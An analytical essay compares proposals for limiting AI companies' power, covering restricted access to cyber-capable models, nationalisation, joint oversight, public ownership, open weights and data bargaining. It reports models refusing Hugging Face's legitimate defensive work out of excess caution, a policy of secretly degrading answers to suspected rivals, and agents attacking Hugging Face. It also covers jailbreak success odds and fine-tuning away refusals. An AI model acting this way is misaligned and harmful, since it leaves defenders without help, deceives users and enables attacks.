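OpenAI restricted part of its Astra model because it had concluded that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would release the model generally but at first give only a small group of testers its advanced cyber abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the group included the American government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI chose the testers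 and declined to name them, so outsiders can't tell whether it turned away any of the testers' competitors.

OpenAI had a good reason not to rely on Astra's refusals alone. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests. An attacker who made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has filters and can close suspicious accounts, but limiting who can ask adds some protection.

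Anthropic offers Fable and Mythos models and, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, keeps the less guarded version for organisations it has vetted. A novelist loses very little without access to that version, but a security firm that Anthropic has rejected may lose customers to one it has approved.

Restricting access gives defenders more time to repair flaws, but perhaps not much. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that some might release them without safeguards. Its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but checking, reporting and repairing them took longer than finding them. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, roughly a thousand times as many as had them.

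Safety is a fairly strong reason for a delay of several months, if the recipients spend it repairing software that everyone uses. It is a much weaker reason to leave frontier models with the same few firms permanently. The restriction will protect people less as rivals catch up, but customers will still depend on the firms.

### When the gatekeepers are the danger

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he argues that the usual response to these risks lets a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen the model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. The company reversed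 the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objected less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it. This is close to Pettit's objection to the kindly master.

He also argues that safety comes from correcting errors, and that more people will find more of them. Medicine and aviation did become safer because people could openly challenge accepted practice. But although investigators publish crash reports for everyone, only licensed pilots may fly airliners. His argument is therefore a better case for publishing what companies learn about their models, and letting qualified researchers examine the models, than for giving everyone a copy.

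The July attack on Hugging Face by agents from OpenAI, a guarded firm, also supports him. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused because their safeguards were too cautious. Forlini reports that Hugging Face said it had to turn to an open-weight Chinese model. The 1 per cent risk in the earlier example is not the same for every holder. A company that tests thousands of agents on hacking tasks may be far more dangerous than a university with a copy of last year's model.

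Konwinski wants a research commons with enough public, philanthropic and corporate support for scientists to work at the frontier without joining a private company. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest developers. It would make researchers less dependent on the companies' cloud credits, but someone would still have to decide whose experiments ran on a limited number of chips. Astronomers have the same problem with large telescopes, and mostly accept the decisions of committees of their peers, who judge written proposals. These committees have some power over researchers, but their membership changes and they don't sell anything.

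### Taking the companies into public ownership

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that AI companies should be taken away from their owners. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and calls control of it a "sovereignty question" that the people must win. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Ackerman writes that outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratories are building something that could cause extinction or exaggerating to attract investors, but neither possibility is a reason to trust the owners.

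He also attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic. As he describes it, regulators could block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because the laws that apply to smaller harms would remain in force. But it is reasonable to ask why a company should help set the threshold for banning its own products.

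Ackerman would pay the owners nothing, whereas France paid large sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He thinks the government could do this under the Defense Production Act of 1950. That act lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, but its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a new law allowing seizures, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay for what it took.

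Who would command the models afterwards matters even more. Ackerman complains that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, but public ownership would complete that process unless Congress also limited what the security agencies could do. The government would no longer face refusals like Anthropic's to allow mass surveillance, because it would own the supplier. Voters can remove a president, but one with exclusive use of the best models would be unusually well placed to ignore an election. Hayek's official would also have a better tool for deciding how people may live.

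Adam Thierer rejects any government ownership of AI companies in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" versions such as shareholdings or profit-sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a soft version in which the government would own half of each large AI company, and Thierer cites reports that senior Trump administration officials have discussed the government taking shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

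Thierer argues that markets show which ideas work because many firms can try them. Officials who co-owned the companies would have to choose which firms and technical methods to support, and would probably choose badly. This is a good argument against having a ministry run the laboratories, but a weaker one against the government holding non-voting shares, since a government that only collects dividends doesn't have to choose a technical method.

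A government with shares in a company would also have a financial reason to regulate it less. Suppose a safety rule would cut the company's annual profit by $2 billion. If the government owned half the company, its share of that loss would be $1 billion a year. Thierer prefers broad taxes or general regulations, but a government that only taxed the company would still lose up to $420 million a year at the American corporate tax rate of 21 per cent. Taxes therefore create a weaker version of the same conflict of interest, though they give officials less reason to favour one company over its rivals.

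### Joint oversight by democracies

Amodei has suggested that democratically elected governments might exercise "some kind of joint governance" over the technology. In September 2026, Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked him whether he would give it up to the government. In the exchange, quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, he said he would to "the right combination of governments", but then said he didn't know about handing it over. He worried that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could, and thought joint governance would take years to arrange.

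Obsolete notes that Amodei has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year, so oversight that takes years might come too late. It also argues that a democratic process would start with whether to build the technology at all. Anthropic helped consult about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide its model, but the company decided what to do with their answers, which Obsolete compares to market research.

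The objection about timing is serious, but it is also a reason to begin at once. The demand for a prior vote is harder to assess. No country held a referendum on electricity, and few people think any should have. But Amodei thinks that AI developers might be endangering humanity, which the inventors of the electric motor did not believe about their own work.

Governments have shared control of a dangerous technology before. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo, which set up joint oversight of the uranium-enrichment company Urenco. A committee of the three governments decides sensitive matters unanimously, and the arrangement has lasted more than fifty years. But it did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s, from taking centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

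The voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose five governments vote independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of supporting an abusive order and a 90 per cent chance of supporting a justified shutdown. If all five must agree, an abusive order will pass about 3 times in 10,000, but a justified shutdown will pass only 59 per cent of the time.

A treaty could therefore require unanimity to put a model to a dangerous new use, but let any two governments suspend one. A justified suspension would almost always pass. But if each government had a 20 per cent chance of supporting an unjustified suspension, at least two would do so about 26 per cent of the time. Real allies do not vote independently, so they might abuse the technology together more often than estimated here. People in countries outside the treaty would have no vote.

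### Furendal's case for collective ownership

In *Collective ownership of AI*, Markus Furendal (2024), a political theorist at Stockholm University, examines several reasons for public ownership of AI and finds that most of them do not require it. Furendal uses "collective ownership" broadly to cover state-run developers, worker cooperatives, and funds that hold AI companies' shares on behalf of citizens.

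One argument for collective ownership of AI is that people deserve a fair share of what their data helped to create. Paying each person separately would give them little, because one person's data is almost worthless alone. Most people who sell theirs through specialised companies can earn only $5 to $15 a month. Furendal therefore treats the data as a common inheritance and compares it to land. In the 1790s, Thomas Paine proposed giving everyone a grant at 21 as compensation for land passing into private hands. But a tax could fund such grants and leave the AI companies in private ownership.

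Automation might also reduce the income taxes that fund welfare states. Here too, Furendal thinks higher taxes on capital could be enough. He sees a political advantage in a citizens' fund, because people who regard taxes as confiscation might accept dividends that citizens receive as part-owners.

A different reason is democratic control. Voters can regulate AI companies, but they mostly react to decisions that managers have already made. Furendal borrows an argument from Dahl's later work that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it is also justified in governing businesses. State-run developers or public seats on company boards would give citizens' representatives a say earlier. This argument applies to any large company, although Furendal thinks it is particularly important for AI. Someone content with elected politicians regulating banks and drug companies from outside will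 probably want the same for AI.

Furendal thinks the strongest reason is that private owners could become powerful enough to undermine the institutions that are supposed to control them. If a company can move its investments abroad, politicians may drop a tax that voters want, even without any lobbying. Giving away some of the company's profits would not change this, because its managers would still decide where to invest. More regulation might not help either, because the company could use the same power to weaken it. These remedies would address the other arguments but not this one, which leaves only changing who makes the decisions.

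This argument has a problem with timing. A legislature too weak to regulate a company is probably also too weak to take over its shares, so collective ownership would have to come earlier, while the legislature was still strong enough for ordinary regulation to work. Furendal's best reply would be that ownership lasts longer, because a public fund that already has a majority of the votes can use them without having to defend a regulation against lobbying every year.

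But a fund can buy shares without getting control. If a fund bought every Class A share in Anthropic, the founders could still outvote it with their single special share. Dividends might also make voters more protective of the companies. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In a 1999 referendum, 83 per cent of voters opposed letting the state spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. People who received an AI dividend might be just as reluctant to support a safety rule that reduced it.

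Furendal also accepts that nationalising Silicon Valley's largest companies might empower Americans but would leave most of the world without influence. *Take Back the Future* (2024), from the British think tank Common Wealth, is wary of state ownership because governments have often used new technology to extend surveillance. It favours many democratic forms of ownership side by side, which would also prevent any single owner from deciding everything.

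### Public computing and a government veto

In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim describes an earlier choice between private and public control. During the First World War, the American government began building a dam and factories on the Tennessee River to make explosives. In 1921 Henry Ford bid for the factories and a lease on the dam, promising cheap fertiliser and a city with a million jobs. Congress turned him down, and in 1933 it created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public corporation that sold cheap electricity across the region. Advocates of a similar arrangement for AI want the government to do more to manage computing capacity, electricity and data.

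A public service can reduce private companies' power even over people who never use it. The hospital described earlier would accept worse terms costing up to $400,000 a year, partly because its next best option cost $200,000 a year more. If a public service cost only $50,000 a year more, that limit would fall to $250,000. Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for such services, argues that a cheap and reliable public option would force large companies to treat customers fairly.

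Keeping such a service at the frontier would be expensive. Furendal cites the Apollo programme as evidence that governments can afford large technical projects. Apollo cost roughly $300 billion in today's money over more than a decade, which would pay for about three years of Anthropic's five largest compute deals once they are fully delivered. A public service that stayed a year behind the frontier would be much cheaper and might suit most schools and hospitals, but it would do little for customers who need the best model.

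Public control also does not guarantee that the public decides. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick found that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had won local support by letting established farming organisations shape its agricultural programme, which then served better-off farmers. The president appoints the TVA's directors, and in 2025 Donald Trump dismissed enough of them to leave the board without a quorum for months. A president could put similar pressure on the directors of a public computing service that rented chips to his critics.

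Kim also mentions non-voting shares, which would give citizens some of the profits but no control, and a golden share, which would let the government veto decisions that threatened public safety but not run the company.

When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the American government obtained a golden share in US Steel, citing national security. Within months, officials reportedly threatened to use the share to keep an Illinois plant working. A safety veto over AI models could also be used to protect jobs or punish critics, unless a law listed the permitted grounds and let the company appeal. With those limits, a veto would probably be better than the improvised letter that took Fable 5 off the market.

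### Giving everyone a copy

Open-weight release reduces a developer's power more directly than any of these arrangements, because the developer cannot recall the copies. People could keep using a model even if its developer changed its terms, went bankrupt or came under pressure from the US government.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can take the model away from a criminal who has downloaded it. A company that finds an attacker on its own service can close the account and improve its safeguards, but someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, attackers could have used the model to look for the same thousands of software flaws as Anthropic's partners, and they would have needed only one that defenders had not yet repaired.

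A developer could instead publish the weights once defenders had fixed most of the weaknesses the model could find. Open-weight models have followed the leading ones by only a few months on average, so the public might lose little by waiting. This would work much better for software than for biology, because engineers can repair a program but cannot give everyone immunity to a new virus.

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) doubt that open models would spread power very far. The best closed models may stay ahead, and people need capital to profit from an open one. If a model could test one promising invention a day on each chip, someone with one chip could test one a day, while a company with 100,000 chips could test 100,000 and patent whatever works. Open models might therefore make the owners of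 compute more powerful.

### Equal service and the right to take one's records

Another approach is to leave the companies in private hands but limit whom they can refuse to serve. English law has long required innkeepers to take in travellers who can pay, unless there is a good reason to refuse. In 1913, AT&T promised the American government that it would connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines. Konwinski similarly points out that the internet's shared protocols let people build new services without a network owner's permission.

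For AI companies, a duty of equal service could mean offering similar customers the same terms, and giving notice and a reason before closing an account. Interoperability rules could require them to let users move an agent's records to a rival, and to let rival agents access users' email and calendars. A user with $300 worth of records who could take four-fifths of that value with her would lose only $60 by leaving. Some evidence suggests that such rules lower prices. Brian Viard (2007) found that AT&T cut its prices for toll-free calling once business customers could take their numbers to another carrier.

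Requiring companies to serve everyone would conflict with safety, because they sometimes have good reason to refuse a customer. The rule would need an exception for dangerous uses, and a company could use that exception to exclude a competitor. It would be easier to forbid companies from secretly giving some customers worse answers. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have refused users it suspected of copying its model, but it would have had to tell them. Some copiers would learn how to avoid suspicion, but honest customers would find out that the company had misjudged them and could complain or leave.

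These duties would also give power to the regulator that enforced them. Friedman complained that the railway commission protected the railways from lorries. His complaint is a reason to make such rules simple and to let customers sue under them without waiting for an official to act.

### Bargaining over data

Vincent and colleagues propose giving bargaining power to the people who supply AI companies with information. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the value goes to whoever can collect and process it at scale. They want journalists, researchers, artists and others to license their work through joint organisations, and to block companies that train on it without a licence.

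Suppliers gain from acting together because most of them are easy to replace individually. Suppose ten newspapers report much the same events. If one refuses to license its articles, an AI company loses $1 million, because the other nine cover nearly everything. Bargaining separately, the ten can therefore get at most $10 million in total. If they all refused together, the company might lose $100 million, and they could bargain for a share of that. They could also bargain over how the company uses their articles, for example by refusing to let it train surveillance tools on them.

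Competition law may treat this bargaining as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state that it is legal, though they admit in a footnote that workers could also form harmful cartels. American songwriters set a precedent in 1914, when they founded ASCAP to license performances that no single composer could keep track of. It became so strong that the government sued, and since 1941 it has operated under a court-approved settlement that limits what it can do.

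High licence fees could also strengthen the largest AI companies, which could afford them when a new rival might not. Vincent and colleagues suggest a common pool of data that everyone except the market leaders could use freely. But a strike by writers would have limited effect on models that have already learned from their work, and Goldstein and Salib argue that developers now rely more on problems with checkable answers.

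Bargaining organisations would also need to answer to their members. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, sold AI companies access to its contributors' answers. When contributors complained, according to Furendal, the company pointed to its terms of service. A bargaining organisation might respond to complaints the same way if its members could not elect its leaders.

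### What each proposal would change

| Proposal | Who gains power | Who can remove them | Risk that grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best models with a few guarded firms | The firms, and officials who can block their choices | Boards or founders for the firms; voters, indirectly, for the officials | Firms favour some customers and exclude critics or rivals |
| Nationalisation | The president and the agencies that run the models | Voters, while elections remain fair | The government uses the models against its opponents |
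| Joint oversight by democracies | The member governments | Each country's voters, but only for their own government | Deadlock, or abuse by allies acting together |
| Citizens' fund | The fund's managers, if its shares carry enough votes | The legislature, or citizens if they elect the managers | Voters protect AI profits at the expense of safety |
| Public computing | The agency that allocates the chips | The president or legislature | Political favouritism in who gets computing time |
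| Golden share | The government that holds the veto | Voters | Officials use a safety veto for other purposes |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with enough compute to run the model | Nobody | Misuse that no one can stop by withdrawing the model |
| Interoperability and equal service | Customers, rivals and the regulator | The government or legislature, for the regulator | Companies have to serve people who will misuse or copy their models |
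| Collective bargaining over data | Organisations of writers, researchers and other suppliers | Their members, if they elect the leaders | Fees that keep new developers out of the market |
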